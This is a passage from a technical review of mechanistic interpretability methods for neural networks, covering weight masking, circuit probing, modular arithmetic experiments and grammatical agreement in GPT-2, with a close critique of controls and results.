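The models turn each image into a vector and choose the image whose vector is least similar to the other three, where the similarity of two vectors is their dot product (the sum of the products of their entries). A toy version shows what the tests should find. Suppose a compositional model gives each image two numbers, one for inside and one for contact. An image that follows the combined rule gets (1, 1), and an odd image that breaks only the inside rule gets (0, 1). The total similarities are

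$$\text{rule-following image: } 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, \qquad \text{odd image: } 1 + 1 + 1 = 3,$$

so the model correctly picks the odd image.

A subnetwork that keeps only the inside number still solves this problem, because three images have a 1 and the odd one has a 0. If the odd image breaks only the contact rule, all four images have a 1, so the subnetwork can do no better than chance. Removing the inside number has the opposite effect.

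A model that uses a template might instead give each image a single number: 1 if the image matches "inside and touching" and 0 otherwise. A mask can keep or remove this number but cannot split it. The table gives the accuracy of both toy models in percent.

| Toy model | Part still active | Odd image breaks "inside" | Odd image breaks "contact" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | Everything | 100 | 100 |
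| Compositional | Inside subnetwork only | 100 | 25 |
| Compositional | Everything except the inside subnetwork | 25 | 100 |
| Template | Subnetwork trained on "inside" | 100 | 100 |
| Template | Everything except that subnetwork | 25 | 25 |

Accuracy on the target rule minus accuracy on the other rule is +75 for the compositional model's subnetwork and −75 for the model with that subnetwork ablated. For the template model, both differences are zero. Real networks can fall anywhere between these two cases, so Lepori and colleagues treat structural compositionality as a matter of degree.

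Half of this pattern can appear without modularity if one rule is easier than the other. For example, inside might be easier to recognize than contact, so that any heavy damage leaves a model with 70 percent accuracy on inside and 50 percent on contact. Removing the contact subnetwork then gives 50 − 70 = −20, which looks like modularity. Removing the inside subnetwork gives 70 − 50 = +20, whereas a modular model should give a negative number.

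Convincing evidence therefore needs the predicted pattern for both subroutines. Neuroscientists call this a double dissociation, in which damage to one brain region impairs one function but spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. Saha and colleagues describe it as the gold standard for modularity in neuroscience.

The toy model also explains why a simpler test without masks can mislead. Zerroug and colleagues took networks that had learned a combined rule with more than 80 percent accuracy and tested them on the component rules without further training. The networks did worse on the components, but this doesn't show that they hadn't learned them separately, because a compositional network can also fail this test. Take an inside problem in which contact varies, with the images (1, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The fourth image is the correct answer, but it and the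 third both have a total similarity of 2, so the network cannot tell them apart. Its contact detector interferes with a task that needs only the inside detector. A mask can switch off the contact detector and reveal that the inside detector works.

### Results in trained models

The subnetwork test was significant in all 16 conditions that Lepori and colleagues analyzed. In each, the subnetwork did better on the rule used to train its mask than on the other rule. The ablation test was significant at the 5 percent level in 8 of the 16 conditions.

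The perfect score on the first test is less impressive than it looks, because mask training pushes towards a subnetwork that does well on one rule and badly on the other, whatever the full model does. When the mask is trained on the inside rule, contact never helps to find the odd image, so the sparsity penalty removes weights that serve only contact. Responding to contact can even cause errors when it varies between the images.

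The ablation results are better evidence about the model because mask training does not optimize for them. If none of the 16 conditions had a real effect, about 0.8 of them would be expected to be significant by chance. If the tests were also independent, eight or more would be significant about once in three million attempts. The tests are not independent, because the conditions share architectures and rules, but chance is still a poor explanation for eight significant results.

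The eight other results do not show that those models used templates, because a real effect can be too small or too variable to reach significance. The two subroutines may also share early weights, such as those that detect the outlines of the shapes, in which case removing one would damage both.

Shi and colleagues, whose arithmetic networks shared more weights near the input, found that separation between functions depended strongly on training. Their index of separation is higher when the influence of the selected weights is concentrated on single functions. In the deepest hidden block, its median ended at 0.28 without a sparsity penalty and at 0.88 with a fairly strong one. A penalty on squared weights, which resembles the common practice of weight decay, gave less specialization than penalties that push weights to exactly zero. A network that is able to separate two functions may therefore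 fail to do so because ordinary training does little to encourage it.

A weight mask can also miss functions that are separated into different subspaces. Saha and colleagues found this kind of separation in pretrained language models and recurrent networks, where one subspace mostly reflects sentence structure and another mostly reflects meaning, although the same neurons contribute to both. They tested the subspaces by retrieving similar sentences, not by ablation, so the result does not establish that the models use the two separately.

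### Pretraining and the vision transformers

Lepori and colleagues compared models trained on the odd-one-out task from random weights with models trained on it after pretraining. Pretraining made the ablation pattern more consistent in BERT-Small but had no clear effect in the image models.

One possible reason is that predicting missing words trains BERT on grammatical number in many contexts. A subject's number affects verbs, pronouns and other words, so it is useful to represent it separately from any particular verb. Pretraining on images may do less to encourage a network to represent whether one outline touches another. The experiment does not test this explanation. Pretrained weights also contain more useful structure for a mask to select, as the experiments with random transformers and trained embeddings showed. But that would mainly help the subnetwork when it runs alone, and would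 not by itself explain why removing the subnetwork leaves performance on the other rule intact.

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) found some independent evidence of a difference between language and vision models in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*. They used masks to split classifiers into smaller components, then checked whether the components together still gave the original model's answers. They concentrated on inputs close to a decision boundary, where a small change can switch the answer. On these inputs, the components of language transformers largely preserved the original answers, while those of image models often did not. However, each component handled a set of possible answers rather than a step in the computation. A model could split cleanly in this way without having separate subroutines, so the result agrees only loosely with *Break It Down*.

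*Break It Down* also includes vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Some of these models never learned the task, so they give no evidence for or against modularity because they have no working solution to analyze.

These failures are unsurprising given the benchmark's results. Zerroug and colleagues trained a vision transformer and ResNet-50, a convolutional network with the same number of weights, on each of the 103 rules. With 1,000 problems per rule and random starting weights, the transformer averaged 35.1 percent and ResNet-50 averaged 44.8 percent. After pretraining on unlabelled images from the benchmark, they averaged 65.5 and 67.7 percent. When the pretrained networks learned all the rules together from 10,000 problems per rule, they averaged 81.6 and 93.1 percent. Vision transformers can therefore learn most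 of these rules, but they need more data or better starting weights.

Later work on a different task suggests that pretraining can affect the internal organization of vision transformers as well as their accuracy. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) trained vision transformers to judge whether two objects have the same shape and color. In a harder version, the transformers received two pairs of objects and judged whether the pairs had the same label ("same" or "different"). Transformers that started from CLIP (pretrained to match images with captions) or DINOv2 (pretrained on images alone) reached at least 97 percent accuracy on both versions.

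In the CLIP models, attention stayed mostly within each object in roughly the first half of the layers, then reached across objects and into the background in the later layers. A transformer trained from random weights on the simpler task had almost no heads that attended mostly within objects. In the early layers of the CLIP models, shape and color also occupied separate subspaces. Replacing an object's color information with that of another image could change the model's judgment without disturbing the shape information. This is fairly direct evidence of two separable intermediate steps in an image model, though the method replaces parts of the vectors rather than masking weights.

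### The random-model control

Since a mask can extract useful behaviour even from random weights, Lepori and colleagues repeated their procedure on untrained models. They still found subnetworks that could perform a subroutine, but the models left after removing these subnetworks did not show the compositional pattern. The control covered ten conditions and left out the Wide ResNet. Ablation results differed significantly between trained and untrained models in seven of the ten.

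The control confirms that a subnetwork's success when it runs alone is weak evidence of what the model has learned. The control is less informative about ablation, because a random model cannot solve the task even before ablation. Its accuracy is likely to be near 25 percent on both rules and will stay there afterward, so the difference between the rules will be close to zero for almost any mask.

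The control therefore cannot detect the problem of unequal difficulty. In the earlier example, heavy damage lowered accuracy to 70 percent on inside and 50 percent on contact. That gap can only appear in a model that could do both tasks before the damage. In a random model, accuracy is already at chance on both tasks, even if one is easier.

A better check would be to remove as many random weights from the trained model as the subnetwork contains, as Lepori and colleagues later did with GPT-2. If this hurts performance on contact more than on inside, then some of the apparent modularity of contact is due to its difficulty.

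### How the mask settings were chosen

Lepori and colleagues searched for the mask-training settings that made each trained model look most compositional on validation data. They reused those settings for the random models instead of searching again.

Choosing settings on validation data guards against those that work only by luck on particular images or sentences, because the final test uses other examples. But the search still favors settings with large ablation differences. If three settings give differences of −2, −5 and −30 points for the same model, the search selects the last one. The published result is then evidence of whether some mask can separate the two rules, but not of how clearly a typical mask separates them.

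The first question is reasonable, because a badly tuned mask search can miss structure that exists. In the toy template model, no setting would produce a difference of −30, since the single number cannot be split. Real models are less clear-cut, and a search over enough settings may find a mask that happens to damage the easier rule less. Reporting the whole range of results would show how much they depend on the choice of settings.

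Reusing the settings makes the comparison with random models uneven, because they were chosen by a search on the trained models only. Settings can matter a great deal, as penalty strength did in subnetwork probing, so a separate search for settings might well have led to better subnetworks in the random models.

Giving the random models their own search would probably have changed the ablation results less, because a random model with some weights removed is still a random model. The selection of settings for the trained models is therefore the more serious concern. It could have raised the number of significant ablation results above 8 of 16, and a separate search for the random models would not correct that.

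### The subject is always the second word

All the sentences begin with a word such as "the", followed by the subject, a phrase such as "near the clerks", and then the verb. A model can therefore find the subject's number from the second word, without using grammar.

Because of this shortcut, the mask may have found a subroutine for the number of the second word instead of the intended one, for the number of the subject. This does not undermine the claim about modularity, because a part of the model that detects the number of the second word is still a subroutine, and one can still test whether removing it spares the part that detects the number of the verb.

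Sentences such as "Near the clerks, the farmer knows many people" would distinguish a subnetwork that relies on position from one that identifies subjects. The second word there is "the", so only the latter should succeed. Pretrained BERT-Small was trained on text with subjects in many positions and could have either kind of subroutine. A model trained only on the odd-one-out sentences only needs to learn to use the second word.

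### Separate parts and repeated use

Lepori and colleagues conclude that networks may be able to learn compositional solutions without special symbolic mechanisms. Csordás and colleagues had concluded from their masks that ordinary networks do not learn compositional solutions. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) presents both conclusions and calls the evidence mixed.

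Much of the conflict arises because the studies tested different properties. *Break It Down* tests specialization, which Csordás and colleagues also found to some degree. Their negative result was about reuse, since their networks learned the same addition twice.

The odd-one-out task cannot show whether a network would do this. The same network processes all four images, one at a time, so the same weights must compute "inside" for each image, and there is no second place where the network could have learned the function again.

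Csordás and colleagues distinguish reuse from composition. A network can combine modules while still having several copies of one of them, and it can also share weights without combining modules usefully. To test reuse with the same rules, researchers could train one model on both "inside and contact" and "inside and number". They could then train a mask for the inside rule on each combination and check whether removing one subnetwork also disables that rule in the other combination.

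A disagreement about new combinations remains. On SCAN, masks trained on "jump" alone and on other verbs in longer commands did not keep all the weights needed for "jump twice". *Break It Down* has no comparable test, because its models are trained on the full combined rule.

The rules also combine more simply than the steps in $(c + d) \times e$. Inside and contact are independent judgments about the same image, and the model only has to check that both are true. In the arithmetic expression, the second step needs the result of the first, so the network has to pass that result along. Success with parallel rules therefore does not imply success with sequential steps.

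In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied sequential steps in larger language models without using masks. One task asks for the Spanish translation of a word's antonym, and another asks for the birth year of a film's director. They decoded the model's vectors at each layer into words and looked for the intermediate answer. In a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights, the antonym appeared before its Spanish translation. In the film task, the birth year appeared without any detectable sign of the director.

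Most cases were clearly of one type or the other: in 82 percent of the correctly solved examples analyzed, the signal for the intermediate answer was either very weak or strong. Tasks with stronger signals were only slightly more likely to have high accuracy, so both routes can lead to correct answers. The method might have missed signals it cannot decode, but interventions on the vectors supported the distinction. On this evidence, the same model can solve one two-step task through an intermediate result and another directly, so finding separate subroutines for one task is weak evidence of how the model solves another.

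## Testing for intermediate variables in modular arithmetic

*Break It Down* used a separate set of problems for each subroutine, so Lepori and colleagues could train a mask on right and wrong answers. Most intermediate steps have no such problems. For example, a model that computes $a^2 + b$ outputs only the total, not $a^2$. Circuit probing instead examines the vectors that a block produces on the way to the answer. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) first posted the method as *Uncovering Causal Variables in Transformers Using Circuit Probing* and later retitled the paper. Before applying the method to grammar in GPT-2, they tried it on three arithmetic tasks with known steps, where they could compare it with other methods.

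### From a hypothesis to a circuit

Circuit probing starts with a guess that the model computes a certain variable, such as the grammatical number of the subject. If a block computes this variable, its updates to the residual stream should fall into two groups, one for singular subjects and one for plural. Researchers label each example with the variable's value. For $N$ examples, the labels define an $N$ by $N$ table of ideal similarities, with a 1 for each pair of examples with the same value and a 0 for every other pair.

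A block usually does several things at once, so its full output rarely matches the table. Lepori and colleagues therefore freeze the weights and train a mask over the block's neurons so that the updates match the table as closely as possible. They do this at one token position, usually the last, where the model makes its prediction. They don't train a head, so nothing outside the block can learn the labels. They search each block separately.

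They then test the circuit in two ways, with a nearest-neighbor test and with ablation. For the nearest-neighbor test, they run the masked block on the training examples and store one randomly chosen update for each value of the variable. They assign each new example the value of the stored update closest to its own. This test is strict because a single stored update has to represent every input with that value. For ablation, they remove the circuit and measure how well the rest of the model does its original task.

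Circuit probing uses the labels only to decide which examples belong together, so it cannot distinguish a variable from a one-to-one recoding of it. For example, searching for $b^2$ is the same as searching for $-b^2$, because any two inputs with the same value of one also have the same value of the other. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe the block as computing something isomorphic to the variable.

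### The loss

Mask training uses the soft nearest neighbor loss. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, give its standard form. For a batch of $n$ examples with vectors $u_i$ and labels $y_i$, it is

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\; y_j=y_i} e^{-d(u_i,u_j)/T}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-d(u_i,u_k)/T}}$$

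The fraction is the probability that a randomly picked neighbor of example $i$ has the same label as $i$, where close neighbors are more likely to be picked than distant ones. The temperature $T$ controls how much distant points count. Frosst and colleagues define $d$ as the squared distance between the vectors. Circuit probing uses the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors and runs from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite directions).

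Suppose a batch contains three neighbors for an example, and only the first shares its label. If all three are at distance 0.5, the probability of picking the right one is 1/3 and the example contributes 1.10 to the loss. If a mask moves the first to 0.1 and the others to 1.0 and 1.2, then at $T = 1$ the probability is

$$\frac{e^{-0.1}}{e^{-0.1}+e^{-1.0}+e^{-1.2}} = \frac{0.905}{1.574} = 0.57,$$

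and the contribution falls to 0.55.

The equation that Lepori and colleagues print differs from the standard form in two ways. It has no logarithm, and leaving it out would change how much each example counts but not the direction of training. With the logarithm, an example at a probability of 0.01 has 50 times as much influence per unit of probability as one at 0.5. More seriously, the printed exponent has no minus sign, so a larger distance makes the term larger, and minimizing the formula would push examples with the same value apart. The sign would be right if the distance symbol stood for cosine similarity.

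This is probably a misprint rather than an error in the experiments. Lepori and colleagues describe the loss correctly in words, and a mask trained to push apart examples with the same value would be unlikely to reach 99 percent on the nearest-neighbor test. The documentation for NeuroSurgeon, the library that implements circuit probing, refers readers to the paper for the loss.

Even the correct formula can give a low loss when a class forms several separate clusters, provided that each cluster contains only that class. Frosst and colleagues demonstrated this by giving each class two clusters, and minimizing the loss left both in place. A mask can therefore reduce the loss without bringing together all examples with the same value. The nearest-neighbor test detects this because one stored update can represent only one of the clusters.

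### The NeuroSurgeon library

NeuroSurgeon works with ResNet image models and common transformers, including BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers. Users can mask single weights or whole neurons and train the mask with hard concrete or continuous sparsification. The library includes a simple baseline that removes the smallest weights without training a mask.

Much as Csordás and colleagues had done with other networks, Lepori and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on addition and multiplication. They then trained a mask for each operation. The subnetworks selected by the two masks overlapped more in the first layer than in the second, and were almost the same in the first layer's feed-forward block.

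Another library, AutoCircuit, uses the name *Circuit probing* for a function that implements a different method. The function runs subnetwork probing at several circuit sizes and scores the connections between components.

### Two ways to compute a difference of squares

In the first experiment, a model learns to compute $a^2 - b^2$ modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing by 113). Since $a^2 - b^2 = (a+b)(a-b)$, the model could square both numbers and subtract, or multiply their sum by their difference. For 10 and 3, the first method gives 100 − 9 and the second gives 13 × 7. Both equal 91, so the model's answers cannot show which method it uses.

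Lepori and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and vectors of 128 entries. Its input has three tokens: the numbers $a$ and $b$, and a final token that stands for 113. The model predicts the answer at the final token. Each number from 0 to 112 is a separate token with its own trained vector, so numbers are not split into digits. The model trained on 60 percent of the 12,769 possible problems and reached 100 percent accuracy on the rest.

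They searched for four variables in the attention block and compared circuit probing with two classifier probes, one linear and one with a hidden layer of 256 units. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Method | $a^2$ | $-b^2$ | $a+b$ | $a-b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit probing | 99 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear classifier | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Nonlinear classifier | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

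All three methods suggest that the squares are intermediate variables, but the classifiers' scores are weaker evidence than they appear. A classifier that can identify $a$ can memorize its square. The vectors have 128 entries and there are only 113 numbers, so the vectors for different numbers can be linearly independent, which lets a linear classifier assign them any labels. Hewitt and Liang's arbitrary word tags exposed the same problem. A linear classifier cannot memorize the sum this way, because the sum depends on both numbers. The linear classifier might score about the same on the squares even if the attention block only passed on the identities of $a$ and $b$ and the feed-forward block did all the arithmetic.

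Circuit probing has to meet a harder condition. Modulo 113, the numbers 2 and 111 have the same square, because $2^2 = 4$ and

$$111^2 = 12{,}321 = 109 \times 113 + 4.$$

(Lepori and colleagues use this pair as their example but print $4^2$ instead of $2^2$.) The numbers $x$ and $113 - x$ have the same square. Only 0 has no partner, so there are 57 different squares. The nearest-neighbor test stores one update for each square. If the block passes on only the identity of the number, the stored update for the square 4 represents either 2 or 111, and the test fails on the other. The stored updates then cover 57 of the 113 numbers, which gives an accuracy of about 50 percent. A score of 99 percent means that the circuit treats the two numbers in nearly every pair alike, including 2 and 111.

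The attention block may do this without squaring anything. Each number has its own trained vector, so training could have given the vectors for 2 and 111 a common component, which the attention block would only have to select and move to the final token. The model would still represent the squares and not the sum or difference, which is what the experiment was meant to establish.

#### Large circuits and empty ones

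Removing the circuits had the following effects:

| Variable | Share of parameters in the circuit | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| $a^2$ | 53.3% | 0.8% |
| $-b^2$ | 53.5% | 0.9% |
| $a+b$ | 0% | 100% |
| $a-b$ | 0% | 100% |

Lepori and colleagues take the first two rows as confirmation that the circuits matter for the model's answers, but this is weak evidence because the circuits are so large. The attention block has 512 neurons in the sense used here, 384 in the matrix that computes queries, keys and values and 128 in the output matrix. The two circuits therefore contain about 273 and 274 neurons, and they must share at least 35. Information about $a$ and $b$ can reach the final token only through this block, so removing more than half of its neurons might ruin the model whichever ones were chosen.

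Ablating an equal number of random neurons would normally address this objection, but Lepori and colleagues report this control only for the language models. Here, the random neurons cannot all come from outside the circuit, because only about 239 neurons are outside it, too few to match the circuit's size. NeuroSurgeon can also sample from the whole block, but on average more than half of the sampled neurons would belong to the circuit, making the comparison hard to interpret.

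The empty circuits for $a+b$ and $a-b$ are more informative. The sparsity penalty removes any neuron that does not help to group the updates, and for the sum and the difference it removed every neuron. So when there is no signal, the mask goes to zero instead of keeping an arbitrary set of neurons. An empty mask also explains the score of 1 percent, since a block with no active neurons gives every input the same update.

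Lepori and colleagues warn that circuit probing can provide evidence that a computation is present but cannot yet show that one is absent. An empty circuit might mean that the search failed, or that the variable lies in directions spanning many neurons, as Saha and colleagues found for some functions in recurrent networks.

#### Other ways to test the same hypothesis

Causal abstraction analysis tests a variable by changing its value inside the model. Researchers run the model on two problems and replace the part of the vector thought to hold $a^2$ in the first problem with the corresponding part from the second. If the second problem's first number is $a'$, the model should answer $a'^2 - b^2$. Lepori and colleagues used a version called boundless distributed alignment search, which learns where in the vector each variable lies. After the attention block, the interventions worked in 98 percent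 of cases for $a^2$, 99 percent for $-b^2$ and 1 percent for the sum and the difference.

The causal abstraction result is the best evidence in the experiment that the model uses the squares, because the method predicts one particular answer out of 113. Ablation predicts only that the model will fail, which many kinds of damage can cause. However, causal abstraction analysis requires researchers to specify the whole computation in advance, including how the variables combine, whereas circuit probing requires a hypothesis about only one variable.

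Amnesic probing erases all the information about a variable that a linear classifier could read, then checks whether the model still works. When Lepori and colleagues erased either square after the attention block, accuracy dropped to 1.8 percent. Erasing the sum or the difference lowered accuracy to about 35 percent, even though a linear classifier could not read either one beforehand. Part of these drops may come from the number of dimensions erased. The method can remove up to one dimension fewer than the variable has values, so erasing a sum with 113 values can remove up to 112 of the vector's 128 dimensions.

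Another method, counterfactual embeddings, adjusts the model's vector until a trained classifier predicts a different value from it, then puts the new vector back and checks whether the model's answer changes to match. With the linear classifier, every adjusted vector produced the intended prediction, but the model gave the matching answer at most 1 percent of the time, even for the squares. The adjustments seem to exploit quirks of the classifier and damage whatever the model itself uses in the vector.

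One test, which required no access to the model's vectors, was to train the model further. It learned to compute $a^2$ faster than a new model did and $a+b$ more slowly, as one would expect if it already represented the squares.

### Two tasks with a variable in common

The second experiment returns to the question of reuse that Csordás and colleagues raised. A model of the same size receives a task token, three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ between 0 and 112, and a final separator token. Task 1 depends on $a$ modulo 29 and $b$ modulo 31, and Task 2 on $a$ modulo 29 and $c$ modulo 23. Lepori and colleagues call $a$ modulo 29 the shared variable and the other two the free variables. An efficient model would compute the shared variable once for both tasks and keep the free ones separate.

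Circuit probing and both classifiers decoded the shared variable and the relevant free variable with high accuracy in the attention block. The nonlinear classifier also decoded the other task's free variable, while circuit probing and the linear classifier did not. When the model solves Task 1, some information about $c$ apparently still reaches the final token, and a flexible enough classifier can use it. Causal abstraction analysis supported the relevant variables, with interventions succeeding 93 or 94 percent of the time. It could not test $c$ in Task 1, because no correct description of that task includes it.

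Lepori and colleagues then looked at where the two free-variable circuits were. The circuits were almost the same in the attention block's output matrix but mostly distinct in the matrix for queries, keys and values. In the second matrix, the Task 1 variable was largely in one attention head and the Task 2 variable in another, although neither circuit filled a head or stayed entirely inside one. The researchers therefore removed neurons only from this matrix. The table compares the results with those of amnesic probing, as model accuracy in percent.

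| Variable removed, and the task used to find it | Circuit probing: accuracy on Task 1 | Circuit probing: accuracy on Task 2 | Amnesic probing: accuracy on Task 1 | Amnesic probing: accuracy on Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ modulo 29 (shared), found with Task 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| $a$ modulo 29 (shared), found with Task 2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| $b$ modulo 31 (free), found with Task 1 | 3.2 | 28.1 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
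| $c$ modulo 23 (free), found with Task 2 | 48 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 4.5 |

Removing either task's free-variable circuit ruined that task and left the other partly working. This is a double dissociation, which a difference in difficulty between the tasks cannot easily explain. But the separation is far from complete. The task left partly working still lost about half of its accuracy or more, since the intact model must solve well over 90 percent of the problems for the causal abstraction scores to be possible. Lepori and colleagues also chose which matrix to damage after seeing where the circuits differed, so the table shows the separation at its clearest.

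Removing the shared-variable circuit ruined performance on both tasks, whichever task was used to find it. This is consistent with the model computing $a$ modulo 29 once and using the result for both tasks. However, general damage to the block would produce the same results, and there is no random ablation to rule that out. The free-variable results are some evidence against general damage, since they show that the model can lose a circuit from the same matrix and still solve some problems. Comparing the circuits' sizes would show how strong this evidence is.

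If the model does reuse the computation, this need not contradict Csordás and colleagues, whose networks learned the same addition twice. Those networks had separate input and output units for each of the two pairs of numbers. Here $a$ is always at the same position, and the answer to both tasks is read from the final token, so the model can share the computation without moving anything to a new place.

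Amnesic probing found no difference between shared and free variables, because every erasure ruined both tasks. This is likely because the two free variables end up in the same part of the final vector. The model never needs both at once, and their circuits use nearly the same neurons in the output matrix. Erasing one variable's directions would then also erase the other's. The neurons that fetch the two variables can still be separate, and a mask inside the block can target them.

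Counterfactual embeddings failed here as well. Every adjusted vector reduced the model's accuracy to around 2 percent, including those that changed only the irrelevant variable and should have had no effect.

### A model that generalizes late

The third experiment tracks a circuit through training. The task is $a^2 + b$ modulo 113, and the model trains on a third of the possible problems, about 4,256. Under these conditions it shows grokking, fitting the training problems early but learning to solve new ones much later. Accuracy on new problems rises slowly over the first 10,000 passes through the data, then climbs quickly and is almost perfect by pass 17,500.

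In 2022, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the complete algorithm of a small model that groks. They found that, despite the sudden improvement, the circuit for the general solution formed gradually and was complete before accuracy on new problems caught up. Lepori and colleagues wanted to see whether circuit probing could reproduce this finding from a hypothesis about one variable.

They searched for $a^2$ in the attention block at successive stages of training. Circuit probing's accuracy rose gradually and exceeded 90 percent before pass 10,000, while the model was still doing poorly on new problems. The linear and nonlinear classifiers decoded $a^2$ almost perfectly from nearly the beginning.

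The loophole in the first experiment also explains the classifiers' result. Even a model that only memorizes the training problems must represent the value of $a$, and a classifier can compute the square from that value. Circuit probing scores well only after the model begins to treat $a$ and $113 - a$ alike, which helps with the general solution but not with memorizing.

The same difference appears with $b^2$, which the task does not require. At the end of training, both classifiers decoded it with 100 percent accuracy, while circuit probing reached 54.9 percent. That is close to the 50 percent expected from a block that passes on only the identity of $b$. These scores hardly changed during training.

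The $b^2$ result also bears on whether a mask can build an ability that the model lacks. The experiments on random weights left open how a mask over a trained model would do on a task that follows a regular rule but has no use in the model's own work, such as squaring $b$. Circuit probing failed on this task in the same block where it succeeded for $a^2$, which is good evidence that it did not create the $a^2$ circuit by itself. Too few masks can't explain the failure, since a mask over 512 neurons has $2^{512}$ settings and there are only about $2^{301}$ ways to sort 112 numbers into pairs. The early stages of training, which come close to a random-model control, also support this conclusion, because circuit probing for $a^2$ scored lower there.

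#### When ablation of a failed circuit does damage

Removing the circuit for $b^2$ from the attention block destroyed the model's performance, just as removing the circuit for $a^2$ did. Anyone who looked only at the ablations would conclude that the model uses $b^2$.

Lepori and colleagues do not regard this as a problem. The nearest-neighbor test had already shown that the circuit does not compute $b^2$, so nobody could predict what removing it would do. That is a fair defence of the procedure as a whole, but it means that ablation cannot validate a circuit by itself and can only add evidence to a successful nearest-neighbor test. The same limit applies to the ablations in the first experiment.

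The way the loss works may explain why this circuit was not empty, unlike those for $a+b$ and $a-b$, and why removing it harmed the model. Many examples that share a value of $b^2$ also share $b$, so a mask can lower the loss by keeping neurons that identify $b$, even if 2 and 111 stay in separate clusters. The model needs $b$ for its answer, so removing those neurons harms its performance. This partial solution was not available for the sum in the first experiment, because two different problems with the same sum always differ in both numbers. Grouping the updates by $a$ or by $b$ would not have brought them together.

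Amnesic probing also gave misleading results. Erasing $a^2$ reduced accuracy on new problems to nearly zero throughout training, and erasing $b^2$ also lowered it throughout, though less by the end. Lepori and colleagues explain that both squares can be read from the identity of the number, so removing every trace of the square also removes the number.

In causal abstraction analysis, interventions on $a^2$ worked better as training went on, and those on $b^2$ never worked. In all three experiments, causal abstraction analysis reached the same conclusions as circuit probing wherever researchers could apply it, and it gave more direct evidence about what the model uses. Circuit probing also cannot set a variable to a new value, because nobody knows how several circuits in one block combine into a single update. Circuit probing has the advantage in tasks such as predicting the next word, where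 no one can write down the full computation.

### Controls on the comparison

Lepori and colleagues tested two of the differences between circuit probing and the classifiers other than the mask. One is that the classifiers read the residual stream, while circuit probing works on the update from a single block. When they trained the classifiers on the updates instead, the results were very similar.

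Circuit probing also uses a different loss from the linear classifier. To test how much the loss contributes, they used the soft nearest neighbor loss to train a linear map on the model's vectors, then evaluated it with the same strict test. The map had 113 outputs, so it had as many trained parameters as the linear classifier. This contrastive linear probe had low accuracy overall. It scored higher on relevant variables than on irrelevant ones in the first two experiments, but not in the third. The loss alone therefore cannot explain the success of circuit probing.

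The control also shows that a probe can score low even when the information is present. The contrastive probe failed on $b^2$, although the linear classifier had decoded it perfectly from the same kind of vectors. Either the contrastive probe's training went badly or one stored example per value was too few. A circuit could in principle score low for the same reasons. In the third experiment, the high score for $a^2$ makes this unlikely for $b^2$, because both searches used the same block, loss and test. A low score would leave more doubt without a successful search to compare it with.

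## Subject-verb and pronoun agreement in GPT-2

Grammar suggests individual variables that a language model probably needs, even though nobody can write down everything the model computes. In their fourth experiment, Lepori and colleagues looked for two such variables in GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They used GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and vectors of 768 entries, and GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 entries.

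### Two kinds of agreement

An English verb agrees with its subject in number, so "The keys are on the table" is correct and "The keys is on the table" is not. A reflexive pronoun agrees with its referent, the noun it refers to, as in "The consultants injured themselves" rather than "The consultants injured herself". The hypothesis is that GPT-2 computes the subject's number when it is about to predict a verb, and the referent's number when it is about to predict a reflexive pronoun.

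Lepori and colleagues generated the beginnings of sentences from templates that Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen published in 2018. Each beginning contains one distractor, a noun that is neither the subject of the main verb nor the referent of the pronoun. "The farmers that the taxi driver admires" should continue with "are", and "the mechanics thought the pilot hurt" with "herself" or "himself". The researchers trained the masks on the updates at the last token of each beginning, where the model predicts the verb or pronoun. Each dataset had 2,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples.

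After removing a circuit, the researchers compared the model's scores for "is" and "are" to test verb agreement. For pronouns, they compared "themselves" with "himself" and, separately, with "herself". They ran the same tests on sentences with two distractors, such as "the customer that the skaters like and the ministers hate", which mask training had not included. If the circuit handles agreement in general, removing it should also impair agreement in these sentences.

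Adding a distractor does not rule out every shortcut. The subject is the second word in all the verb examples that Lepori and colleagues print, as it was in the BERT-Small experiments, so a circuit that computes whether the second word is singular or plural would pass both tests. The pronoun sentences are more varied. In "the mechanics thought the pilot hurt", the referent is the fifth word.

### Layer 6 in GPT-2 Small

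For verbs and for both pronouns, removing the circuit in the attention block of layer 6 (counting from 0) lowered accuracy the most. Accuracy fell on sentences with one distractor and with two. Removing five random sets of neurons, each the same size as the circuit, did not lower accuracy. Lepori and colleagues describe the drop as substantial, but they plot the accuracies without listing them. Other blocks showed the same pattern less strongly.

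The nearest-neighbor test gives some further support for this location. It stores one update for singular and one for plural, so guessing would score 50 percent. Circuits in most attention blocks did well, but those in feed-forward blocks did well only from about layer 6 onward. A feed-forward block has no direct access to the subject's position, so it depends on information that earlier attention blocks moved to the last token. Lepori and colleagues infer that the number reaches that token in layer 6 and is absent before then. The claim that it is absent earlier is too strong, because their own linear classifiers decoded the number from early layers. The number may be present earlier in a form that a classifier can use but that no selection of feed-forward neurons separates cleanly.

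The circuits for verbs and pronouns had few neurons in common, although they were in the same block and heads 0, 3 and 7 seemed the most important for both. Lepori and colleagues call the small overlap surprising. GPT-2 may retrieve grammatical number separately for verbs and pronouns, or the block may contain many sets of neurons that group the updates equally well, with each search finding a different one. Training several masks for the same variable would help to distinguish these explanations. If two verb circuits overlapped as little as a verb circuit and a pronoun circuit do, the low overlap would not be evidence of separate mechanisms.

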